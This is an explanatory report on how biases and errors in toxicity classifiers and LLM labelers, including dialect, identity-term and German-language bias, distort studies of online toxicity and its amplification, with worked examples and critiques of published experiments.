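On the artificial sentences, the first version of Perspective's toxicity model had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", which means that a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model separated toxic from harmless sentences well when both contained the word, but it scored all of them too high. A later version, trained with the method of Dixon and colleagues, raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". On real comments, the improvement was mostly in short ones, and there was none for some groups, such as Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

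Good values on all three measures don't guarantee equal flag rates. Suppose harmless comments score 0.6 if they mention a group and 0.1 if they don't, while all toxic comments score 0.9. Every AUC is then 1.0, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags every harmless comment that mentions the group. Borkan and colleagues added another measure, the average equality gap, to detect such shifts in scores. In the later version of Perspective, the BPSN AUC for "black" was 1.0, but a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a typical harmless sentence about 82% of the time.

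Detoxify's unbiased model reduces identity-term bias but doesn't remove it. Unitary gave more weight in training to comments with identity labels, and reports less biased scores for harmless sentences that name a group. According to Hanu and the Unitary team, the training used labels for nine identities, including Muslim, Black, and gay or lesbian, but not transgender, Latino or Asian. The labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so this method doesn't directly address dialect bias.

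Maiorova and Hadi P (2025) ran Detoxify on about 337,000 comments on political TikTok videos. They describe a model trained on over 1.8 million comments, which fits Detoxify's unbiased variant. The comment "They would only be deporting brown, black, and gay people" scored 0.7, although it criticises deportations. Their examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how common such errors are.

### Profanity, reclaimed slurs and implicit hate

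Hanu and the Unitary team warn that Detoxify will probably classify a comment with swear words as toxic even if the writer is joking or mocking themselves. Whether this is an error depends on what the study measures. Many raters find swearing rude, so a high score may agree with Jigsaw's labels, but a researcher studying hostility between users would count the same score as a false positive. If a forum relaxes its rules on swearing, its measured toxicity could rise without anyone becoming more hostile.

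Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the same words can be friendly or abusive depending on who says them to whom. A classifier that receives only the text can't distinguish the two uses, whatever its threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, cites earlier tests in which Perspective had trouble with reclaimed slurs, negation and counterspeech (posts that object to hate speech and often quote it). A classifier could therefore show rising toxicity if more users start to challenge racist posts.

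Classifiers miss many insults that contain no rude words. In the TikTok comments, Maiorova and Hadi P found that "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" scored 0.0005. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers recognise only with background knowledge. But classifiers don't depend entirely on swear words. Detoxify scored Unitary's example, "Women are not as smart as men", at 91.41%.

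People can also avoid detection on purpose. Nogara and colleagues cite research in which replacing words with widely known antisemitic codes substantially lowered Perspective's scores. If a site bans slurs and its users switch to codes, the classifier's TPR falls. If prevalence and the FPR both stay at 5%, a fall in the TPR from 70% to 50% lowers the flag rate from 8.25% to 7.25%, which would look like a 12% reduction in toxicity.

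### German and other languages

Perspective scored German text much higher than comparable text in other languages. Nogara and colleagues compared about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries. Since German speakers might write ruder tweets, the researchers also translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English. The German versions scored higher than the translations by a median of 0.085, whereas Italian tweets scored almost the same as their translations.

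Translating Italian tweets into both German and English gave a similar gap, so the gap probably doesn't arise just because translation software softens insults. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones, even though they are unlikely to be ruder.

The size of the bias depended on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would have removed ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations, compared with about four times as many at a typical threshold. Subtracting a constant from every German score would therefore not correct the bias.

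The cause is unknown. Umlauts and particular words did not explain it, but ten exact values made up more than 10% of all German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. If one of these values lies close to a study's threshold, a small change in the threshold could greatly change the German flag rate.

Nogara and colleagues list published work that may be affected by this bias, including a study that found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory on Telegram more toxic than English ones. They tested only Perspective, so other classifiers may not have the German bias. Detoxify's multilingual model isn't a suitable substitute for Perspective on German text, because Unitary trained it for seven languages that don't include German.

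### Guard models and LLM labelers

Newer language models still show dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which models described African Americans positively when the prompt named the group, but made negative judgements when dialect was the only cue. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that the safety filters of image generators also fail when the dialect of a prompt changes.

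*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for AAE texts than for texts in mainstream white English, and they often scored the AAE version of a text lower. Reward models work similarly to LLM labelers, but they predict which answer people prefer rather than whether a text is toxic.

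*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three open LLMs as labelers on statements about minority groups in 60 language varieties. Most of the statements came from translation software or from rules that alter standard text. The models' accuracy differed between a dialect and the standard language by only about 4 percentage points on average. Their agreement with human ratings was much worse, at 49%, although this counts only exact matches on a scale with several levels.

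The small gap in accuracy is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Suppose a labeler is wrong about 10% of texts in both varieties, but its errors are all missed insults in the standard language and all false alarms in the dialect. Despite equal accuracy, its flag rate is 10 points too low for the standard language and 10 points too high for the dialect. Texts generated by rules may also lack the vocabulary, such as reclaimed slurs, that causes many errors in real posts.

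Researchers who use Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or an LLM labeler therefore need to measure its error rates by dialect on their own texts. They could also try adding each text's likely dialect to the prompt, as Sap and colleagues did for human raters, but they would need to check that this reduces errors and doesn't just lower every score.

### Language models trained to avoid toxicity

A biased classifier can also change the texts that a researcher later measures. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. All four used labels from Civil Comments, either to select harmless training text or to steer the output away from toxicity.

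The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. They tested another method at different strengths. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English without this method, and almost 400 times as high at the highest strength tested.

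Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models were less fluent and strayed from the topic more when the tweet was in AAE. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where AAE and mentions of minorities are more common in comments labeled toxic.

If a detoxified model writes less African American English and mentions minorities less often, a classifier that overrates the toxicity of such text will give its output lower scores partly for that reason. Anyone comparing a model before and after detoxification should check how the dialects and topics of its output have changed.

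### When the mix of texts changes

Suppose 5% of posts are toxic in each of two dialects, A and B. A classifier has a TPR of 70% in both, but its FPR is 5% in dialect A and 15% in dialect B. It therefore flags 8.25% of posts in dialect A and 17.75% in dialect B. If dialect B's share of all posts grows from 10% to 40%, the overall flag rate rises from 9.2% to 12.05%, a 31% increase, even though 5% of posts are still toxic.

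The false rise equals the change in dialect B's share times the gap between the flag rates, or 0.30 × 9.5 = 2.85 points. Correcting for the first period's average error rates makes the false rise larger. The average FPR in that period was 6%, so the corrected prevalence is (9.2 − 6)/(70 − 6) = 5% for the first period, which is right, but (12.05 − 6)/(70 − 6) = 9.5% for the second, which makes toxicity seem to have almost doubled.

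If each dialect's share of posts and error rates stay constant, the bias doesn't change the direction of a trend that both dialects share. When toxicity rises from 5% to 10% in both dialects and dialect B stays at 10% of posts, the flag rate rises from 9.2% to 12.4%. The measured rise of 3.2 points is smaller than the true rise of 5, as with any imperfect classifier. The direction can be wrong only if toxicity moves in opposite directions in the two dialects and the changes nearly cancel. For example, with equal shares, a rise of 5 points in dialect A and a fall of 5.5 in dialect B lower true toxicity by 0.25 points, but the flag rate rises by 0.11.

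A change of topic can have the same effect as a change of dialect, though it may also change real toxicity. According to Borkan and colleagues, raters labelled 28.4% of the Civil Comments posts that mention gay or lesbian people as toxic, compared with 8.0% of all posts. If such posts grew from 1% to 5% of a similar site, true toxicity would rise by about 0.8 percentage points even if people discussed each topic as before. A classifier that over-flags the word "gay" would overstate this rise.

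### Comparing like with like

To remove the effect of a changing mix, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Divide the posts into groups by dialect, language or topic, and have people who know the dialect or language label a random sample from each group in each period. Calculate the TPR and FPR for each group. With 1,000 posts in dialect B from the example, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points for the FPR but 13 points for the TPR, because only about 50 of the posts would be toxic.
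2. Compare the periods within each group. In the example, the flag rate stays at 8.25% in dialect A and 17.75% in dialect B, so the false rise disappears. If a group's error rates have changed between periods, its flag rates aren't comparable without a correction.
3. Combine the groups with the same weights in both periods. With the first period's mix, the overall flag rate is 0.9 × 8.25 + 0.1 × 17.75 = 9.2% both times.
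4. To estimate how toxicity changed on the site as a whole, correct each group's flag rate with that group's own error rates, then weight the results by each period's actual shares. In the example, this gives 5% in both periods.

The third and fourth steps serve different purposes. Holding the mix of posts fixed shows whether posts of the same kind became more toxic, but it leaves out any real change caused by a shift in topics or users. Measuring how much toxicity people encounter on the site requires the actual mix.

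The dialect groups are less certain when a model infers them. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls recognising dialect from written text "tricky and contended". Suppose the dialect model puts 20% of posts from each dialect in the wrong group, regardless of their content. In the example, 31% of the posts labelled "B" are then actually in dialect B in the first period, and 73% in the second. The flag rate for posts labelled "B" rises from 11.2% to 15.2%. After reweighting to the first period's apparent dialect mix, the overall flag rate still rises from 9.2% to 11.05%, so about two thirds of the false trend remains.

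The dialect model's errors also depend on content. Davidson and colleagues note that the model may rely on some of the same words that lead a toxicity classifier to flag a tweet. It could then place a harmless AAE post without those words in the white-aligned group and so exaggerate the difference between the groups. Keeping only posts or users with a high dialect probability, as Davidson's and Sap's teams did, makes the groups purer but omits people who switch between dialects.

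Inferred dialect is also a poor guide to race. In tweets from survey participants, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between inferred AAE and African American identity. A researcher should have speakers of the dialect check a sample of the model's assignments from each period, and should repeat the analysis with several probability cutoffs. If the trend depends on the cutoff, the data can't separate a change in toxicity from a change in who is posting.

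### Judging individual posts

A classifier can measure a trend correctly and still be unfair to some writers. In the example with constant shares, it flags 5% of harmless posts in dialect A and 15% of those in dialect B. If a platform deleted every flagged post, about 58% of deletions in dialect A would be mistakes, compared with 80% in dialect B. Davidson and colleagues consider the datasets they tested valuable for research but advise against using them to take action against users.

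The harm depends on how a platform uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe a classifier that gives high scores to comments containing the word "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay topics there. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones straight away, acceptable comments about gay topics may appear sooner, and people who write about other subjects have to wait.

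## Designing a study of amplification

Reweighting can remove the effect of a changing mix of dialects or topics, but only for differences that someone recorded. It is safer to plan the comparison so that both sides contain the same kind of text, because the classifier is then more likely to make the same mistakes on each.

### The baseline and the quantity to report

A researcher can measure amplification by comparing input with output, treated people or systems with untreated ones, or the period before an event with the period after it.

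Comparing input with output is the most direct test of amplification, but the process often changes more than toxicity. If a language model rewrites forum comments, the originals may be short and full of slang while the rewrites are long and grammatical, and a classifier trained on forum comments may have very different error rates on the two. Adding a second model's rewrites of the same comments helps because both sets of rewrites are machine-written and share a source, so more of the classifier's error is likely to cancel when they are compared. However, this comparison only shows whether one model's rewrites are more toxic than the other's, not whether either set is more toxic than the originals.

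The researcher also has to choose between measuring the proportion of posts that are toxic and the number of toxic posts. Suppose a person reads 100 posts a day in a chronological feed and 140 in a feed ranked by expected engagement, and 5% of the posts are toxic in both. The ranking leaves the proportion unchanged but raises the number of toxic posts the person sees from 5 to 7 a day. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) separates the two effects in a large experiment in which users shared fewer toxic posts. More of that fall came from users viewing fewer posts than from a lower probability of sharing toxic ones. A researcher who saw only the count might have overestimated how much users' behaviour towards toxic posts had changed.

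A study that compares shares of toxic content should report both shares and their difference in percentage points, because false positives pull the ratio between them towards 1.

### Language models playing the telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) used language models and written texts to adapt the game in which players whisper a message from one to the next and compare the last version with the first. In each 50-step chain, the first model received a human-written text and an instruction. Each later model received the same instruction and the previous model's output.

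The researchers used six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each chain used copies of a single model and had one of three tasks: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, or continuing it. The 20 starting texts were ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. The researchers ran five chains (seeds) for each combination of model, task and text, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts. They scored the texts' toxicity with Detoxify and used other tools to measure their positivity, difficulty and length.

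For each model and task, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 100 chains:

score after 50 steps = I + s × starting score

If s is 1 and I is 0, texts keep the scores they started with. If s is 0, the starting score makes no difference to the expected final score. To estimate where toxicity would settle if the chain went on, the researchers apply the line to its own result again and again. The score stops changing at the value l for which l = I + s × l, which gives

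position = I/(1 − s)

Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor. After k rounds of 50 steps, the predicted score is l + sᵏ × (starting score − l), so the distance from the attractor shrinks by a factor of s in each round, provided that s is between −1 and 1. They therefore define

strength = 1 − s

With I = 0.02 and s = 0.2, for example, the position is 0.025 and the strength is 0.8. A comment that starts at 0.90 would have a predicted score of 0.20 after 50 steps and 0.06 after 100.

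The method assumes that texts with a given score would change over the next 50 steps just as texts with that score did over the first 50. To check this, the researchers fitted the line to only the first 10 steps and compared its predictions with the texts' scores after 50. They judged by eye that the two matched well.

Toxicity fell very quickly towards zero with every model and task. Its attractors were stronger than those for the other three properties, exceeding those for length by 0.24 to 0.47 (95% interval). Across all properties, continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest. Continuing a text gives a model so much freedom that it may leave the original subject behind. In one example, GPT-3.5 started from a furious comment to a former friend about the Vietnam War, and after 50 continuations the text had become a tender farewell to someone who had died.

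Perez and colleagues also argue that testing a model on only one step can be misleading. With one starting text, Mistral-7B's inspired versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Someone who tested only one step might therefore choose the wrong model. This is weak evidence about the two models in general, because it comes from a single text with five chains per model. Six models form 15 pairs, and each pair can be compared on 60 combinations of text and task, so there were 900 opportunities for such a reversal, and some would occur by chance. Across all the starting texts, the researchers found no clear difference between any two models in the level at which toxicity settles.

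### What measurement error could do in the telephone game

Perez and colleagues did not estimate Detoxify's error rates on their texts. The effects described here follow from the study's design and are not findings of the paper.

Noise in the starting scores flattens the fitted line. If only a fraction r of the variation in those scores reflects real differences in toxicity, and the rest is unrelated noise, then

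measured s = r × true s

Suppose the true line is 0.02 + 0.5 × starting score, the average starting score is 0.40 and r is 0.8. Noise then reduces the measured slope to 0.4, so the strength appears to be 0.6 instead of 0.5. Because the fitted line still passes through the averages, I rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and the apparent position, the level at which toxicity settles, rises from 0.04 to 0.10.

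The researchers' choice of toxicity texts could add to this problem. They picked five social media comments with scores spread evenly from the lowest in the collection to the highest. A comment chosen for its extreme score is more likely than others to have a score that is too extreme, so even an equally toxic rewrite would tend to score closer to the average. Running more chains from the same comment would not help, because they would all start from the same incorrect score. Choosing the starting texts by raters' votes, and using those votes in the regression, would avoid most of this effect.

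This noise could also explain part of the difference between properties, because length is a character count and has no measurement error. But if r is 0.8 for toxicity, noise can add at most 0.2 to the difference in strength, which is less than the lower end of the interval for the difference between toxicity and length. Noise in the starting scores also can't explain the main result, because the scores after 50 steps were close to zero whatever the texts had scored at the start.

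Models are hard to compare when their scores are bunched near zero. The 95% intervals allow differences of at most about 0.007 between the models' settling points. Each model had 100 final texts per task, so a single text with a score of 0.9 would raise the average by 0.009, which is more than that. Counting the final texts above a threshold would be more informative, but it would require many more chains. If a model turned one harmless text in 1,000 into a toxic one, 100 chains would most likely include no such case.

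Detoxify's error rates may also change when a model rephrases a person's text. The comment to the former friend originally called him an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, it accused him of "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The comment is still a reproach, but it is now written in a polite style that is rare in the comments on which Unitary trained Detoxify.

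An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 40% of the starting comments are toxic, and the classifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on them, which gives a flag rate of 39%. After rewriting, 30% are still toxic, but the TPR on the polite versions is 40% and the FPR is 1%. The flag rate drops to 12.7%, a fall of about two thirds, although the share of toxic comments has fallen by only a quarter.

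Using the first model's output as the baseline removes much of this problem, because both texts being compared are then machine-written. Perez and colleagues tested whether later steps matter by comparing the scores after each later step with those after the first. In most cases, the difference became clearer along the chain. Style can still drift in later steps. In one chain, Mistral-7B's output went from 12 hashtags in one step to 283 in the next, and the researchers removed such hashtags before their main analysis.

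### Prompts and completions

A simpler design gives a model the beginning of a text and scores what it writes next. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) did this for seven open models with toxic and non-toxic prompts, and scored the output with Perspective. Two of the models had both a base version and an "instruct" version, which the developer trained further to follow instructions.

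| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| LLaMa 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, which cannot be right, because Mistral 7B's expected maximum score after toxic prompts was 0.86 and an average can't be higher than the maximum. The figures are more likely the usual measure with this name, the share of prompts with at least one completion scoring above 0.5.

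The design holds the prompts and scoring constant, so it works well for comparing a base model with its instruct version. Small differences in error rates also cannot explain gaps as large as those in the table. Some structured error probably remains, because instruct models sometimes object to a prompt, and an objection that repeats the insult may get a high score. In one completion from the study, the model finishes an insult and then refuses to engage with such language.

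These percentages do not show whether the models amplified the toxicity of their prompts. With several completions per prompt, many harmless prompts can lead to at least one toxic completion even if toxic completions are rare. To measure amplification, a researcher would compare each prompt with one randomly chosen completion of similar length. Even this comparison could mislead, because prompts are fragments. One prompt in the study breaks off in the middle of a swear word, which a classifier may not recognise until the completion supplies the rest.

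### Random assignment and the browser experiment

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether people write more toxic posts when they see more of them. In 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, who installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks after an initial two-week period, the extension hid every post, comment and reply with a toxicity score above 0.3 from 391 randomly chosen participants. Detoxify's original model scored the English texts.

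The researchers interpret a score of 0.3 as three in ten raters calling a text toxic, although the original model learned from majority votes, not from the share of raters who called each text toxic.

The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms offered the treatment group, and the average toxicity of what that group saw was 73% lower than in the control group. The platforms' algorithms did not make up for the hidden posts, since the average toxicity score before hiding was 0.064 in the treatment group and 0.063 in the control group.

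The average Detoxify toxicity score of treated users' own posts fell by 0.011 on Facebook (30% of the average level) and 0.019 on Twitter (25%). There was no significant effect on YouTube. The researchers had planned to include likes and retweets, but left them out because treated users could not share posts that the extension had hidden, so toxicity among shared posts would have fallen even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

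Random assignment makes the two groups alike before the treatment, apart from chance differences. Both groups also used the platforms in the same weeks, so news events and changes to the sites affected them equally. But the classifier scores texts that people write after the treatment begins, and if the treatment changes the kind of text they write, it can also change the classifier's error rates.

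Suppose a site randomly chooses half its users and shows them a request not to swear. In both groups, 10% of posts are hostile and the FPR is 5%. The TPR is 65% in the control group but 50% in the treated group, because fewer of the treated group's hostile posts contain swear words. The classifier therefore flags 11% of posts in the control group and 9.5% in the treated group. A researcher would report that hostility fell by 14%, although the request changed only the wording. With enough users, this false effect would be highly statistically significant.

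A significant difference in a well-run randomised experiment is therefore good evidence that the treatment changed something about the texts, but it does not establish that toxicity changed. In the browser experiment, people who saw less swearing may have sworn less themselves while remaining just as hostile. This counts as a real fall in toxicity if raters object to the swearing, and as structured error if they don't. The researchers had GPT-4o sort what users saw into 26 topics, and only two topics changed significantly. That makes a large shift in subject matter less likely, but the check did not cover what users wrote.

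A second complication is that the researchers could calculate the toxicity of a user's posts only for days when that user posted. If hiding toxic posts kept some users from joining angry arguments, average toxicity could fall even if nobody wrote more politely when they did post. The researchers could still compare everyone they had randomly assigned by using the total number of toxic posts per user, counting days with none as zero.

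*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two larger randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Unlike the browser experiment, the trials did not find that people who saw less offensive content also produced less of it. The second trial, in 2023 and 2024, also used a classifier to filter posts and comments in the feed. The platforms and filters differ, so the Nextdoor result doesn't refute the browser experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that toxicity spreads this way everywhere.

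### Two feeds for the same person

An audit of a ranking algorithm can compare two feeds for the same user at the same moment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that user followed. The user, the time and the followed accounts are the same for both feeds, so a difference in content comes from the algorithm's selection.

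The users themselves labelled the tweets, which appeared in random order with both feeds mixed together, so if users became tired or stricter as they went on, this affected both feeds about equally. Users rated qualities such as the author's anger and hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, which are related to toxicity in Jigsaw's sense but not the same.

Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile towards political out-groups by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Standard deviations make different outcomes comparable, but a reader can't tell from them how many more hostile tweets a user would see, so a study of amplification should also report the share of hostile tweets in each feed.

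Structured error could remain even in this design. Readers may see more hostility in tweets by political opponents, and if the algorithm selects more of those tweets, the readers' labels would exaggerate the amplification. Milli and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets. GPT-4 has a different weakness, because it received only the text, without images or linked pages. The two sets of labels gave similar results, which is more reassuring than agreement between two classifiers trained on the same comments, since those may well share their mistakes.

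A researcher who scored these feeds with Detoxify alone would face a harder problem. If the algorithm promotes political tweets, its feed will probably mention religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations more often, which raises the false-positive rate only in that feed.

The chronological feed also doesn't show what Twitter would be like without an algorithm, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them and may have learned to write what it promotes. Both effects would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so Milli and colleagues may have underestimated the algorithm's long-term effect on content.

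### Counts before and after an event

Sometimes researchers can't assign a treatment or observe what would have happened without it. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech on Twitter, now X, from January 2022 to June 2023, before and after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. They collected English posts containing terms from a fixed list and kept those that Perspective scored at 0.7 or higher for toxicity and 0.3 or lower for sexually explicit content.

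The weekly number of such posts was about 50% higher after the purchase. To check whether people were simply posting more, the researchers also counted posts with the common words "thing", "any" and "tell", which rose by only 8%. These figures imply that hate posts grew by about 39% relative to other posts (1.50/1.08). Likes on hate posts rose by 70%, compared with 4% in the sample of ordinary posts.

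The word list, thresholds and language are the same in both periods, but the sampling of ordinary posts differs because X cut off the researchers' access to its data during the study. They had collected posts in five five-minute intervals a day, but for 2023 they had only one interval a day. To compensate, they used a random fifth of the earlier posts. They also left out December 2022, for which they had only posts containing the word "thing".

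The researchers also read 100 random posts that the filter had flagged and judged 91 to be harmful. Most of the others were counterspeech, reclaimed slurs or pornography. This makes it unlikely that false positives produced the whole increase. If every flagged post before the purchase had been harmful, and the entire 50% rise had been false positives, only about 82% of the flagged posts in the two periods together would have been harmful. A random sample of 100 would then rarely contain 91 harmful posts. But a single pooled sample can't show whether the share of false positives changed, so reading 100 posts from each period would have been better.

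Researchers also can't learn about the posts the method misses by reading the ones it flags. If people who used coded language under strict moderation returned to slurs when moderation was relaxed, the count would rise even if the amount of hate stayed the same. Ruling this out would require labels for posts outside the filtered sample, including posts with none of the listed terms.

Even a perfect classifier could not identify the cause of the increase in hate speech. The increase began shortly before the purchase, and the site's users changed over the same months, as some people left for competitors. Hickey and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to any policy at X. Measuring hate speech on another platform over the same period with the same method would show whether it was rising there too.

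### Grading a model with the classifier that shaped it

A classifier can't fairly measure a language model's toxicity if the developers used the same classifier to filter the training data, tune the model or select its output. They have already removed texts that the classifier scores as toxic, so it misses an unusually large share of the toxic texts that remain.

Suppose a model would write 100 toxic texts, and the developer uses classifier A to catch and block 70 of them. That leaves 30, a true reduction of 70%, but A detects none of those 30, so the reduction measured with A is 100%. Suppose a second classifier, B, also catches 70 of the original 100. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B finds 21 of the remaining 30, and the fall from 70 to 21 matches the true reduction of 70%. If the two classifiers share most of their mistakes, B may find only 6, which looks like a reduction of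 91%. False positives would complicate these figures, but a second classifier is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. One method removed training documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest version kept only the 22% of documents that scored 0.05 or lower. Another method filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations of a prompt, and the first to score below 0.01 on a classifier was used. If none did, the lowest-scoring one was used. The next table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 final continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

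| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The researchers filtered outputs with a classifier other than Perspective so that the same tool would not both select and grade the texts. But they trained this classifier on Civil Comments, whose labels also come from Jigsaw, so it probably shares some of Perspective's mistakes. Those shared mistakes may explain part of the improvement in the table.

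The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per continuation. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, and the methods ranked in largely the same order on both. Perspective was therefore a fairly good guide to which method reduces toxicity more, despite the circularity.

Human ratings differed from Perspective's scores on the texts with the highest scores. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer to be toxic than would be expected from the scores, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false positives.

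Some of this would happen even with constant error rates, because false positives make up a larger share of the flags as toxic texts become rarer. But the mistakes were unevenly spread. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept trying to lower this model's scores might mainly teach it to avoid mentioning gay people.

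Human and automatic judgements also differed on dialect. Welbl and colleagues prompted the models with tweets in African American English (AAE) and in white-aligned English. With the strictest training filter, Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the AAE prompts and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters found similar toxicity after both kinds of prompt, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. These ratings can't rule out a modest difference, but they don't support the one that Perspective showed.

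Circularity can extend through several generations of models. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels, tested the resulting models against Perspective's scores, and then used Perspective to evaluate language models built with those labels. A model that had learned Perspective's errors would score well at every stage.

The grader therefore needs training labels from a different source, and nobody should have used it to develop any of the models in the comparison. If one model's developers used the grader and another's did not, the first model has an advantage that may be unrelated to toxicity. When companies don't disclose which classifiers they used, the comparison needs human ratings of random samples of each model's output, chosen without a classifier.

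## How published trends fared when measured again

Many published findings about online toxicity are comparisons based only on a classifier's scores. Researchers can test some of them on Civil Comments by calculating the same trend from a classifier's scores and from the dataset's human labels.

### Longer conversations and toxicity

One of the largest such findings concerns conversation length. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from Facebook, Gab, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter, Usenet, Voat and YouTube. The oldest were Usenet posts from 1989. The researchers divided the comments into 25 datasets by platform and topic, scored them with Perspective, and counted those scoring above 0.6 as toxic.

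They defined a conversation as an initial post and all the comments that follow it. In each dataset, they sorted the conversations into 21 bins by length and calculated the average share of toxic comments in each bin. Longer conversations were more toxic in almost every dataset. Toxicity fell with length only in the Usenet politics group.

Avalle and colleagues cut long conversations into 21 consecutive parts and found that the toxic share stayed about the same from the first part to the last. They suspect that disagreement makes some conversations both long and toxic. In the four datasets where they could estimate users' politics, people in longer conversations had more widely differing views.

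To check their result, the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5. They also repeated the main analyses on another collection, using both Detoxify and IMSYPP, a classifier from a European project on hate speech. When they shuffled the toxicity labels among the comments, almost all of the rising trends disappeared.

Another check addressed the age of the Usenet posts, because Perspective might miss insults that have gone out of use. The researchers relabeled a random share of the non-toxic comments as toxic and recalculated the trend, which was sensitive to small error rates in only one of the four Usenet datasets. But random relabeling affects short and long conversations equally, so this check couldn't show whether Perspective misses more insults in long conversations than in short ones. None of the checks used human labels.

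### The same trend in raters' labels

Yue and Vance made that missing comparison for one platform. They used 1.25 million Civil Comments posts from 270,967 reply threads under 57,769 news articles, and took the majority vote of each comment's raters as the human reference label. They tested seven classifiers, each at its usual threshold and at a second threshold set so that the classifier flagged as many comments as the raters did. They also tested seven LLM labelers.

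The next table gives some of the results in percentage points. "Per reply level" is the slope of toxicity on reply depth. "Per doubling" is the change in the toxic share each time the number of comments under an article doubles. This measure is the closest match to the trend Avalle and colleagues reported.

| Source of the labels | Comments flagged | Per reply level | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
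| Raters' majority | 7.6% | −0.12 | +0.32 |
| Detoxify original, threshold 0.6 | 3.8% | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| Detoxify original, raters' flag rate | 7.6% | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| Detoxify unbiased, threshold 0.6 | 7.0% | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| IMSYPP, usual setting | 37.3% | −0.81 | +1.58 |
| IMSYPP, raters' flag rate | 7.6% | −0.50 | +0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raters' flag rate | 7.5% | −0.04 | +0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, its own verdicts | 22.3% | +0.93 | +1.43 |

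The raters' labels confirm that articles with more comments have a larger share of toxic comments. All 14 classifier settings also show a rise, but its size depends heavily on the threshold. From 10 comments to 1,000 (about 6.6 doublings), the toxic share rises by about 2 percentage points by the raters' labels, by 1 point with Detoxify at its usual threshold, and by more than 10 points with IMSYPP at its usual setting. Avalle and colleagues used these two classifiers to check Perspective. When both are set to flag as many comments as the raters do, both come close to the raters' trend.

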